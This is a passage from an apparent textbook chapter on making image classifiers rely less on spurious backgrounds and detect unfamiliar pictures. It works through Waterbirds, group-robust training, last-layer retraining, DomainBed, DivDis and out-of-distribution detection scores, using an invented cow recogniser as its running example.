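ImageNet scores are a poor guide to choosing a small network. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) fine-tuned five CLIP models on CCT20, a collection of wildlife-camera pictures. The largest model scored highest, at 80.0. But ViT-B/32 scored 70.6 and CLIP's version of ResNet-50 scored 74.5, even though ViT-B/32 did better on ImageNet.

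So the makers need their own test, with pictures the model hasn't seen in training, and that is harder to build for a pretrained model. If they train a network from scratch, they can keep every picture from a given farm out of training. OpenAI has not published CLIP's 400 million training pictures, so nobody outside the company can check whether a given photograph is among them. If the makers find a picture of a cow on a beach through a web search, CLIP may well have been trained on it. The experiment that removed similar pictures suggests that such overlap doesn't explain CLIP's general robustness, but it doesn't rule out that a particular test picture was in the training set.

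The safest test pictures are therefore ones that the makers take themselves after the pretrained model's release and never put online. They could photograph cows on 20 farms that supplied no pictures for fine-tuning, then test four candidates on the photographs: the pretrained model as it is, a small classifier trained on its vectors, a fine-tuned version, and an ordinary ImageNet network fine-tuned on the same pictures as that version. They should compare the results for brown cows and indoor cows separately, because a fine-tuned model could do best on average and still be the worst of the four on indoor cows.

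## Retraining so that the classifier relies less on background

Suppose the makers test their four candidates and even the best one misses many cows in barns. They could photograph more cows in barns or change how they train on the pictures they already have. The table lists the remedies roughly from least to most demanding. A counterexample is a picture in which the shortcut gives the wrong label, such as a cow in a barn or a sheep in a meadow.

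| Remedy | What the makers must supply | Counterexamples needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Crop to the animal | a program that finds the animal, in training and in use | no |
| Swap backgrounds | rough outlines of the animal in a few hundred pictures | no |
| Reweight groups | the setting of every training picture | yes |
| Train for the worst group | the same, plus pictures of every group for tuning | yes |
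| Retrain the last layer | a small set with equal numbers from every group | yes |

### Birds pasted onto backgrounds

Researchers usually compare these remedies on Waterbirds, a collection that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. Seabirds and waterfowl have the label "water bird", and all other birds have the label "land bird". About 95% of each kind appear against the matching background in the training pictures:

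| Training pictures | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Water birds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test pictures, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. A network that used only the background would get 95% of the training pictures right but only half of the test pictures, and none of the water birds on land. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the network gets wrong most often.

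### Cropping to the animal

The simplest way to stop a classifier using the background is to crop it out. A detector finds the animal, and the classifier gets only that part of the picture. In Beery's wildlife experiment, cropping more than halved the error rate.

Removing backgrounds from the training images does not make a classifier ignore them, so they also have to be removed from the images it is used on. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained a network on birds from the Waterbirds dataset shown against plain grey. On other birds against grey, its accuracy was 95.5% for the type of bird it classified less accurately. On images with the backgrounds restored, its worst-group accuracy was 75.2%, barely better than the 73.8% of a network trained on the original images.

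A farm would therefore have to run the detector on every picture, and the classifier could never recognise a cow that the detector had missed.

### Swapping the backgrounds

A classifier trained on animals against many backgrounds needs no detector in use. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, did most of this work by program:

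1. People divided 287 Waterbirds pictures into a 16 × 16 grid and marked the squares that contained the bird.
2. A network learned from these to find the bird in all the other pictures.
3. A second program filled the hole that each bird left behind.
4. During training, the software resized, shifted and rotated each bird and pasted it onto a random background.

The software doesn't need a description of each background. It first picks a label at random, then a background from a picture with that label. In the invented cow collection, half the cows would get backgrounds from cow pictures, 95% of which are grassy, and half would get backgrounds from other pictures, 10% of which are grassy. Grass would then appear behind 52.5% of the cows and the same share of the other animals, so it would no longer predict the label.

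Background swapping did best when Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 counterexamples from the Waterbirds training set. It reached a worst-group accuracy of about 92%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training. The next best method reached 79.1% and needed exact outlines of every bird.

Filling the holes with the picture's average colour lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. To simulate careless outlines, the researchers worked out the marked squares from exact outlines of the birds. Accuracy fell sharply when they counted only the squares that lay entirely within the bird, but hardly at all when they counted every square the bird touched. Someone outlining cows should therefore include any doubtful square.

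Other ways of varying the pictures can lower worst-group accuracy. Without counterexamples, it fell from 33.4% to 15.9% when the researchers blended pictures together, pasted pieces of one into another and shifted the colours. They suspect these changes made the network rely more on backgrounds, but didn't test this.

Waterbirds probably overstates how well background swapping works, because its test pictures were also made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. The gain was smaller on the hardest version of a collection of computer-generated dog pictures, where worst-group accuracy rose from 51.3% to 64.3%. CLIP got 79.9% there with no further training. The study's third collection, of vehicle pictures, was also synthetic, so these results don't show how well the method works on ordinary photographs. Roder and Schweighofer also acknowledge that random pasting produces implausible scenes, which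 for the invented recogniser might mean a cow standing on the sea.

### Making rare groups count for more

If the makers know the setting of every training picture, they can leave the pictures alone and change how much each one counts. The invented collection has four groups: 4,750 cows on grass, 250 cows off grass, 500 pictures without cows on grass and 4,500 without cows off grass. To give the groups equal influence, the makers set

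weight of a picture = 1 / (number of groups × number of pictures in its group)

Each cow on grass gets a weight of 1/19,000 and each cow off grass gets 1/1,000, so a cow off grass counts 19 times as much. The rule "grass means cow" gets every picture right in two groups and every picture wrong in the other two, so its weighted accuracy is 50%, compared with 92.5% when every picture counts the same.

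Grass also stops counting as evidence, because half of the weight for each label now falls on grassy pictures. An animal whose shape favours "cow" by 10 to 1 is labelled a cow with 91% confidence in every setting, instead of 99% on grass and 36% off it. On a farm where grass really does go with cows, the lower confidence means that the classifier is ignoring useful information.

On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues got the same effect by drawing pictures from each group equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0%.

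But reweighting can't add variety, and a large network can memorise the 250 cows off grass. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way until it got every training picture right, including all 56 water birds on land, but its worst-group accuracy on the test was 60.0%. Once the loss on those 56 pictures is close to zero, multiplying it by 19 changes very little. The makers have to stop training early or add a penalty on large weights, so that the network can't fit every picture.

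Which pictures are chosen within a group also matters. *Mind the Tail* (2026) studied how to pick a small training set from Waterbirds. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, which rose to 63.7% when the selection included more counterexamples. With the same number of pictures from each group, choosing easy ones gave 64.0% and choosing difficult ones gave 52.2%. Training on 250 pictures of cows in barns might therefore do little to improve the cow recogniser if most of the cows are half hidden behind gates.

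### Training for the worst group

Equal weights are a guess about which groups need help. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group-robust training, adjusts the weights as training goes on. It replaces the average loss with the loss on the worst group:

average loss = (n_1/N) × L_1 + (n_2/N) × L_2 + … + (n_m/N) × L_m

worst-group loss = the largest of L_1, L_2, …, L_m

Here L_g is the average loss on the n_g pictures in group g, N is the total number of pictures and m is the number of groups. The invented classifiers rank differently under the two losses. As before, shape alone gives the right label in 10 pictures out of 11, whatever the setting.

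| Invented classifier | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uses grass alone | 0.26 | 2.94 |
| Gives both labels 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Uses shape alone | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Uses shape and grass | 0.14 | 1.41 |

The classifier with the lowest average loss uses both shape and grass, but the one with the lowest worst-group loss uses only shape. The grass rule has a higher worst-group loss than using no rule.

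A program could look for the worst group at every step and train only on that, but Sagawa and colleagues found this kind of switching unstable. Their algorithm gives each group a share of influence, q, and changes the shares gradually:

1. Start with equal shares, which would be 0.25 each for the cow recogniser.
2. Draw a picture and compute the network's loss on it.
3. Multiply the share of that picture's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a small number that sets the speed.
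4. Rescale the shares so that they add up to 1.
5. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the picture, by a step proportional to its group's share.
6. Repeat with the next picture.

Suppose the network starts out using grass alone, η is 0.1, and the program has drawn ten pictures from each group. If the network hasn't improved yet, cows off grass will have a share of 60%, grassy pictures without cows 33%, and the other two groups about 3% each. As the network gets better at cows off grass, their share grows more slowly. This procedure adds less than 5% to the running time.

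On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy reached 91.4%, compared with 88.0% with fixed weights and 63.7% with ordinary training. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

Group-robust training is just as vulnerable to memorising. On Waterbirds, a network trained this way with the usual settings fitted every training picture but got only 76.9% right in the worst test group. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised that to 84.6%. Sagawa and colleagues then added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training pictures in the group and C is a constant they chose. They did this because the gap between the loss on training pictures and the loss on new ones tends to be larger for small groups. For the cow recogniser, the added term would be 4.4 times as large for cows off grass as for cows on grass. On Waterbirds, it raised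 accuracy in the worst group to 90.5%, but when they set C too high, accuracy rose for the small groups and fell for the large ones.

Approximate groups can also help. In a task about hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where the shortcut was gender, the researchers grouped the photographs by whether the person wore lipstick instead of by gender, and added four irrelevant features. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. A cow recogniser might still benefit if its makers had recorded "indoors" or "outdoors" instead of grass.

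The 91.4% depends on a good set of pictures for tuning. Sagawa and colleagues chose settings by worst-group accuracy on pictures in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, and they warn that a skewed set would make choosing settings harder. Group-robust training got 82.2% when Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary accuracy to decide when to stop.

### Retraining only the last layer

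The methods above train the whole network differently because they assume it has learned the wrong features, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that it has often learned to recognise the objects too. When they tested a network trained on the usual Waterbirds pictures on birds against plain grey, its accuracy on the worst group of pictures rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. This showed that the network could recognise the birds, but that the backgrounds had more influence on its predictions.

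The last layer of a network adds up features, each with its own weight. In the earlier invented example, the score for "cow" was 3 × grass + 4 × shape. If the network already measures shape well, the makers only need to bring the 3 down towards zero. Kirichenko and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Throw away the last layer and keep the rest fixed.
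3. Train a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group.

The small set should consist of pictures that the network hasn't trained on, because reusing training pictures worked less well. The makers of the cow recogniser could set aside 100 pictures from each group before they start, which would leave 150 pictures of cows off grass for the first step. They would need to know the setting of only those 400 pictures, and retraining takes minutes.

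| Waterbirds, with counterexamples | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, in Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% |
| Ordinary training, in Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% |
| Group-robust training | 91.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% |

Last-layer retraining's 1.5-point lead over group-robust training isn't quite a fair comparison, because last-layer retraining was trained on the balanced pictures that group-robust training used only for tuning. The two figures for ordinary training differ by 11 points, far more than the two remedies do, so how much a remedy seems to help depends heavily on which figure it is compared with.

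Retraining the last layer works only if the earlier layers have kept the information it needs. Kirichenko and colleagues tried it to make an ImageNet classifier rely less on texture. The share of answers that followed shape instead of texture rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, but training a whole network on repainted pictures had raised it to 81.4%. They also tested the method on pairs of digits and photographs like those in Shah's experiment. A new last layer could recover the photograph's label almost as well as a network trained on photographs alone when the digit predicted the label in 99% of the training pictures, but not when it did so in all of them.

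In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) observed that networks sometimes discard key features before the last layer. They trained a new classifier on features from all the layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests. *HSFM* (2026) also updates only the classifier and reports consistent gains, but it has the same limit. If the fixed layers aren't informative enough, they may need retraining too.

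### What Waterbirds leaves out

Most of these figures come from one collection of birds pasted onto scenery. *SpurLens* (2025) points out that vision-language models may get such pictures wrong because the pictures look artificial, rather than because the background misleads the models. All the models it tested still did worse when the background didn't suit the bird.

The scores of large models on Waterbirds are also hard to interpret. Roder and Schweighofer report a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% for CLIP, compared with 70.1% in an earlier test. CLIP's overall accuracy in Roder and Schweighofer's test was 60.0%, not far above guessing between two labels, so it may have had trouble with the category "water bird" as well as with backgrounds. Qwen3-VL, a model that answers in words, scored 70.6% when they told it to ignore the background and much lower without that instruction.

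A more serious objection is that Waterbirds has only one shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested remedies on pictures with several shortcuts, including UrbanCars, a collection of car pictures in which both the background and a nearby object predict the label. They found that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others. Retraining the cow recogniser to rely less on grass may therefore make it rely more on ear tags or fences.

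Listing every shortcut as a group has the same problem as the collection grid. Ten yes-or-no features and two labels already make 2,048 groups, and the classifier's developers still have to think of the features. Beery told her students about a robot vacuum cleaner whose developers had collected many varied pictures of dog mess, after earlier robots had spread it around people's homes. One customer wished they had also collected pictures of rugs, because the robot mistook black stripes for cliffs and kept cleaning the same small square.

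### Ordinary training is hard to beat

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared ordinary training with eight methods designed to help classifiers cope with new sources of pictures. Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven collections, including Beery's wildlife pictures. Each collection comes from several sources, such as different camera locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each source in turn for testing. They gave every method the same number of attempts at finding good settings, and trained 45,900 networks in all.

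No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Method | Average of seven collections | Wildlife pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 47.2 |
| Group-robust training | 65.5 | 47.0 |
| CORAL, the best on average | 67.2 | 46.4 |
| MMD, the best on wildlife | 66.8 | 49.3 |
| Ordinary training, with settings chosen on the test source | 68.9 | 52.7 |

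(CORAL and MMD both push the network to produce similar features for pictures from different sources.)

With ordinary training, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also beat every result others had published for these collections. They attributed this mostly to a larger network, varied crops and colours of the training images, and careful tuning. Many published gains had apparently come from comparing a new method with a weak baseline.

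The last row of the table may be the most useful to the recogniser's makers. Using labelled pictures from the test location to choose the settings raised accuracy on wildlife by 5.5 points, more than any change of method did. A few hundred labelled pictures from a customer's farm might therefore help more than a new algorithm.

Researchers disagree about how to choose settings without such pictures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better results by checking on spare pictures from the training sources than by leaving out one source at a time. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, recommend leaving out one source at a time, combined with ordinary training and a penalty that keeps the network simple. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's result depends heavily on one artificial collection of coloured digits, which accounts for about 2.5 of the 3.2 points by which ordinary training did worse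 when settings were chosen by leaving out a source. On wildlife pictures, the difference was only one point.

DomainBed and Waterbirds test different things, so their results don't conflict. In DomainBed, a group is a whole source. If every training farm shows its cows mostly on grass, giving one farm more weight won't break the link between cows and grass. In Waterbirds, a group is a combination of label and background, and every combination in the test also appears in training. Group-robust training can do a lot to counter a known shortcut when the training data includes known counterexamples, but that doesn't mean it will generally work in new places.

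Work since 2025 supports this narrower view. In the 2026 comparison of eight ways of training CLIP on wildlife pictures, the best beat ordinary training by only 2.5 points at new locations. And when Roder and Schweighofer removed the counterexamples from Waterbirds, the methods that depend on them did worse than no remedy at all:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy with counterexamples | Without |
|---|---|---|
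| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group-robust training | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |

Background swapping still worked because it created its own counterexamples by putting cows on different backgrounds. However, someone must already know that the background is the problem. The method also wouldn't stop a classifier from relying on an ear tag, because the tag would move to the new background with the cow.

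### When the pictures can't settle which rule is meant

If every cow in the training set stood on grass and no other animal did, the rules "grass means cow" and "this shape means cow" would fit every picture equally well, and no reweighting of the pictures could distinguish them. The developers would need information from outside the training set.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use a similar example, with cows on grass and camels on sand. Their method, DivDis, learns several rules and then asks a person which is right. It needs unlabelled pictures from the places where the classifier will work. For two rules, training minimises

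loss of rule A + loss of rule B + λ × (mutual information between their answers)

with the losses measured on the labelled pictures and the mutual information on the unlabelled ones. Mutual information is zero when one rule's answer gives no clue to the other's, and λ sets how much this counts. Simply rewarding disagreement wouldn't work, because rule B could then be rule A with its answers reversed on the new pictures. A further term stops a rule from giving every new picture the same label.

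The program next finds the unlabelled pictures on which the rules' predictions differ most, such as a cow in a barn. A person labels these pictures, and the program keeps the rule that gets more of them right. On Waterbirds without counterexamples, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% with 16 such labels. Two networks trained separately got 34.8%, because both had learned much the same shortcut.

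*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, from the company Aligned AI, is a test of this kind that uses photographs of faces. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has "HAPPY" written across it and every other face has "SAD". A program has to learn to read the expression and the word separately, using unlabelled pictures in which the two sometimes conflict. The customer could have wanted pictures sorted by either one. Asking the customer about one smiling face marked "SAD" settles the rule for all such pictures, whereas an ordinary request for a label would settle only that picture.

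Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that the performance of these methods depends heavily on the mix of unlabelled pictures and the choice of pretrained network. DivDis works best when the shortcut is right for half of the unlabelled pictures, as it is in the Waterbirds pictures that Lee's team used. Accuracy can fall by up to 30 points with other mixes, and by up to 20 points with the second-best pretrained network. Learning more than two rules brought no meaningful improvement.

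Comparing only two possible rules is a problem for cows, because a farm photograph has many possible shortcuts and both rules may be wrong. If a person labels a tagged animal in a barn as a cow, that counts against a rule based on grass but not one based on ear tags. The classifier's makers should ask people to label several kinds of picture, including an untagged cow and a tagged sheep.

### Checking the other groups

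A repair can improve the worst group and still leave some customers worse off. To find out, the makers should run the old and new versions on the same pictures and count the changes in each group. Suppose they have 400 independent pictures per group from held-out farms:

| Group (invented test) | Right before | Right after | Newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 392 (98%) | 380 (95%) | 4 | 16 |
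| Cow off grass | 240 (60%) | 344 (86%) | 112 | 8 |
| No cow, on grass | 300 (75%) | 352 (88%) | 60 | 8 |
| No cow, off grass | 388 (97%) | 368 (92%) | 6 | 26 |

Worst-group accuracy has risen from 60% to 86%, but accuracy has fallen for two groups. By the same calculation as for the meadow and beach pictures, it fell by 3 points, give or take about 2, for cows on grass, so that drop probably isn't due to chance. For pictures with neither cows nor grass, it fell by 5 points, give or take about 3.

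Whether retraining helps depends on the farm. On pictures with the same mix of groups as the training set, accuracy falls from about 95% to 93%. On a farm that keeps its herd indoors, where half the pictures show cows and none show grass, accuracy rises from 78.5% to 89%. That farmer will also get more false reports of cows, because the error rate on barn pictures without cows rises from 3% to 8%. The makers could sell the old version to pasture farms and the new one to farms that keep their herds indoors, or decide before the test how large a loss of accuracy they will accept in any group.

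The makers should also check groups of pictures that weren't used in the repair, such as brown cows, calves and pictures from night cameras, and repeat the ear-tag test from the search for failures. If painting out the tags changes more answers than it did before the repair, the recogniser now relies more on the tags, which are another shortcut. The final check should use pictures from farms that the makers haven't used to choose between repairs, because a repair chosen for its score on one set of barn cows will usually score a little lower on another.

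## Handling unfamiliar pictures once the classifier is in use

A camera on a working farm will eventually photograph something that isn't a cow, sheep, horse or dog, however carefully the makers retrain the invented recogniser. The recogniser will still give it one of those four labels.

### Why the classifier always answers

*What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects*, a blog post by a collaborator of the Plant Village team, describes what users see when they show a classifier something it has no label for. The team's phone app for detecting plant diseases, then in development, gave good results on leaves but reported a damaged crop when pointed at a computer keyboard. At the collaborator's earlier company, people trying out an ImageNet classifier would point the phone at their own faces and get "oxygen mask" or "seat belt". ImageNet had no label for people, but most of its pictures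 of masks and seat belts included a face.

Softmax makes this unavoidable because it uses only the differences between raw scores. Adding 10 to every raw score in the llama example would leave the confidence in "sheep" at 0.81. The confidence shows only how the labels compare with one another, not whether any of them fits. Training doesn't correct this, since every training picture had a right label on the list and the loss depends on the same differences.

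The classifier can also be very confident in a wrong label. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network trained only to tell trucks from cars, which may confidently label a dog "truck" if the dog happens to share the features that distinguish trucks from cars. Similarly, if a recogniser distinguishes sheep from its other labels by their woolly coats, it will label a woollier llama "sheep" with higher confidence.

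### ImageNet-O

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O, the companion to ImageNet-A, to measure this problem. They took ImageNet-22K, a larger collection gathered in the same way as ImageNet, and removed every picture belonging to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They ran a ResNet-50 on the rest and kept the pictures that it assigned to one of those 1,000 classes with high confidence. From these they picked 2,000 clear pictures by hand. One shows a Tyrannosaurus, which looks rather like a triceratops, one of ImageNet's classes.

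"Natural Adversarial Examples" mixed the 2,000 unfamiliar pictures in ImageNet-O with ordinary test pictures from 200 ImageNet classes and ranked them all by confidence, lowest first. If low confidence were a good sign of an unfamiliar picture, the ImageNet-O pictures would come near the top. The paper scored the ranking by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged pictures that are unfamiliar, averaged over all cut-offs. A random ranking scores about 16.67%, because one picture in six comes from ImageNet-O. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, so its confidence did not help identify the unfamiliar pictures, which often received higher confidence than the ordinary ones.

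This is partly because the selection kept only pictures on which a ResNet-50 had been confident. But DenseNet-121, which was not used to choose the pictures, also scored 16.1%, and the best vision transformer reached only 24.8%.

Some of the supposedly unfamiliar pictures may belong to classes the network was trained on. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) found in *ImageNet-OOD* that ImageNet-O includes a class named "pastry dough", although "dough" is on ImageNet's list. A filter that keeps pictures classified with high confidence will tend to collect such cases, because the high confidence is justified.

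### Scores for unfamiliarity

Developers can compute a score for each picture and flag the picture if the score falls on the wrong side of a cut-off. The simplest is the highest softmax probability, which is just the confidence in the winning label:

highest softmax probability = the largest of p_1, p_2, …, p_m

The energy score uses the raw scores before softmax discards their overall level:

energy score = ln[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_m)]

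Energy is the negative of the energy score, so an unfamiliar picture should have high energy and a low energy score. Adding 10 to every raw score would raise the energy score by 10 but would not change the softmax probabilities.

Other scores ignore the labels' raw scores and use the vector v that the network computes just before its last layer. The Mahalanobis distance compares v with the average vector μ_c of the training pictures for each label c, and takes the smallest result:

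squared distance = the smallest, over all labels, of (v − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_c)ᵀ

Here Σ records how much each feature varies in training and which features vary together. If the features are unrelated, the formula takes the number of standard deviations between the picture and the average on each feature, squares these numbers and adds them up. A simpler related measure, the nearest-neighbour score, is the distance from v to the k-th closest training picture.

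Suppose the invented recogniser has only two internal features, body shape and amount of grass. The cow on the beach has an average body for a cow, but its picture has three standard deviations less grass than the average cow picture, so its squared distance is 0 + 9 = 9. The llama's body is two standard deviations from the average sheep's, but its picture has the usual amount of grass for a sheep picture, so its squared distance is 4 + 0 = 4.

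| Invented picture | Raw scores (cow, sheep, horse, dog) | Highest softmax probability | Energy score | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a meadow | 5, 2, 1, 0 | 0.93 | 5.07 | 1 |
| Cow on a beach | −1, −2, −3, −3 | 0.61 | −0.51 | 9 |
| Llama | −3, −1, −4, −4 | 0.81 | −0.79 | 4 |

All three scores separate the meadow cow from the other two pictures. But any cut-off on softmax or distance that rejects the llama also rejects the cow on the beach. The energy score puts the llama and the beach cow in the right order, but only by a small margin. The numbers are invented, but real scores have the same problem.

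### How researchers compare the scores

The usual measure of how well a detector separates unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. Unlike AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, it doesn't depend on what proportion of the test pictures are unfamiliar.

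FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, measures errors at a single cut-off, but papers define it in two ways. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, set the cut-off so that it catches 95% of the unfamiliar pictures, and count how many familiar ones it flags by mistake. Li and colleagues set it so that it accepts 95% of the familiar pictures, and count how many unfamiliar ones get through. A farm can use the first number to estimate how much needless checking to expect and the second to estimate how many llamas it will miss, so a buyer should find out which one a paper reports.

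OpenOOD is the standard benchmark for these scores. Its ImageNet version has a "far" group of three easier collections, one of them made up of textures, and a "near" group of two harder ones. These are AUROCs, in per cent, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

| Score | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4 | 74.3 |
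| Nearest neighbour | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH alters the network's internal features before computing a score. Zhang and colleagues found that no method was best everywhere. For example, the nearest-neighbour score did better than the highest softmax probability on CIFAR-10's small pictures but worse on the near group here. Three years later, *MOOD* (2026) still describes the lack of a single best method as the field's consensus.

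Newer networks do better with the same scores. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), using the highest softmax probability as the score gives the newer ConvNeXtV2-B an average of 89.4 over OpenOOD's five collections, compared with about 82 for ResNet-50. ConvNeXtV2-B's result is slightly better than ResNet-50's with ASH, so upgrading the network can help as much as using a cleverer score. The comparison slightly favors ConvNeXtV2-B because it had already trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of one of the near collections.

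Another approach is to use a vision-language model to compare a picture with texts for things both on and off the label list. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 96.7 on textures for such a method, but only 84.2 on NINCO, one of the near collections. ConvNeXtV2-B got 85.4 on textures and 88.5 on NINCO with softmax alone.

The hardest recent test, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), takes its unfamiliar pictures from ImageNet's own validation set, the same source as the familiar ones. The best combination of network and score still had an FPR@95 of 64.4%. The scores also ranked differently than in the OpenOOD table, which would have been a poor guide to choosing a score for this test. Mahalanobis-type distances were best or close to best for every network, while scores that reshape a network's features, as ASH does, were the weakest group.

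Some of the errors on older collections come from faulty test pictures. When the same researchers cleaned 11 of these collections, the average FPR@95 fell from 22.6% to 12.2%.

### Refusing the llama but not the cow

The classifier should label the cow on the beach but decline to label the llama, which isn't one of its classes. Yang and colleagues tested whether the scores can make this distinction. They collected 31,807 pictures from 637 classes that aren't on ImageNet's list, choosing pictures that otherwise look much like ImageNet's. They then compared these with pictures of listed classes in unusual forms, such as sketches.

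The table gives the average AUROC over 13 networks. A good score should rank pictures of new subjects as stranger than pictures of known subjects, whatever form the known subjects take.

| Score | New subjects against ordinary photographs of known subjects | New subjects against sketches of known subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 39.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.8 | 30.7 |
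| Nearest neighbour | 59.3 | 26.3 |

Every figure in the last column is below 50. With the nearest-neighbour score, a sketch of a subject on the list ranked as more unusual than a photograph of one that wasn't in about three out of four pairs. The newer scores were more sensitive to unusual form than plain softmax was, and their advantage on new subjects nearly disappeared when the pictures came from the same kind of source.

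In one example, the network's confidence in "ostrich" stayed at 98% after the photograph was zoomed in on the bird. On ViM, a score that combines the network's features and raw scores, the original photograph ranked as more familiar than 99% of the pictures of new subjects, but the zoomed version ranked as more familiar than only 61.6% of them. Even untrained networks with random weights scored blurred pictures as more unusual than ordinary ones.

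A sketch differs more from an ordinary photo than a photo of a cow on a beach does, and Yang and colleagues left living things out of their collection because categories such as "herbivore" overlap with ImageNet's labels. The table therefore doesn't measure the chance of confusing a llama with a cow on a beach. It does show that a score can be good on the usual benchmarks mainly because the unfamiliar pictures there differ in style.

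Researchers have responded by changing what they ask of a score. OpenOOD's "full-spectrum" test counts blurred, restyled and resampled pictures of known subjects as familiar, and all the methods found this much harder. By April 2026, ASH did best among the scores of its type in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which used the same test. Another aim is failure detection, in which a score should flag any picture that the classifier gets wrong, for whatever reason. The two aims differ on one kind of picture:

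| Picture | Detecting new subjects | Detecting failures |
|---|---|---|
| Beach cow that the recogniser labels "cow" | accept | accept |
| Beach cow that it labels "sheep" | accept | flag |
| Llama | flag | flag |

Failure detection is closer to what a farmer needs, and the oldest score, the highest softmax probability, does best at it. In Yang and colleagues' tests on ordinary photographs and new subjects, it had an AUROC of 86.9 for detecting failures, compared with 83.1 for energy. However, unusual settings make this task harder too. *TrustLoRA* (2025) found that a network's right and wrong answers are much more difficult to tell apart in such settings.

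### Whether the scores answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues go further and argue that no adjustment of these scores can fix the problem. A score based on softmax or energy measures whether the network is unsure which label to choose. A distance measures whether the picture's features are far from those seen in training. Neither is the same as the picture coming from a different distribution, and the paper gives cases where one is true and the other is not.

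One test of distance-based detection used a ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it told apart with 95% accuracy. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so when the network was shown dogs, its internal representations of them overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance distinguished the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

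Softmax and related methods have trouble with familiar pictures that are ambiguous. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects on the classifier's list, so networks rightly have low confidence in any single label. When Li and colleagues compared only these pictures with pictures of new subjects, the AUROC was around 0.6. A photograph of a cow and a sheep together would likewise lower the recogniser's confidence, although both animals are on its list.

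They also tried bigger networks with more pretraining, which helped, but slowly. Ensembles, which treat disagreement between several networks as a warning, have a more basic problem. With enough ordinary training pictures the networks come to agree, so disagreement no longer flags unfamiliar animals such as llamas. Training a network to be unsure about a set of odd pictures improved detection on most tests, but it would be a poor choice for a cow recogniser because it lowered accuracy on known subjects in unusual forms by more than 10%.

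The diagnosis is convincing, and the cat and dog experiment is more relevant to a farm than it may seem, since training with only four labels does little to make a recogniser learn what distinguishes a llama. Two of the paper's conclusions seem too strong. It calls part of the error irreducible because even a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar features couldn't separate them, but that classifier was linear, and a more flexible one might do better. Whether a picture comes from a different distribution may also not be the right question, since a farmer doesn't mind if a cow does, as long as the label is right.

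Balachandran (2026) replied directly in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, calling the argument complementary and adding that some tests are also faulty. A detector had scored 0.326, far worse than guessing, in a test on scanned documents that counted memos as unfamiliar although the network had trained on them. After Balachandran removed memos from training, the same detector scored 0.911. An audit of 24 standard pairs of collections flagged only one, which was already known to be hard, so this fault doesn't explain away Li and colleagues' results. Balachandran's corrected tests showed the same gap between a classifier given familiar and unfamiliar examples, which could separate them well, and scores based on familiar examples alone, which did worse.

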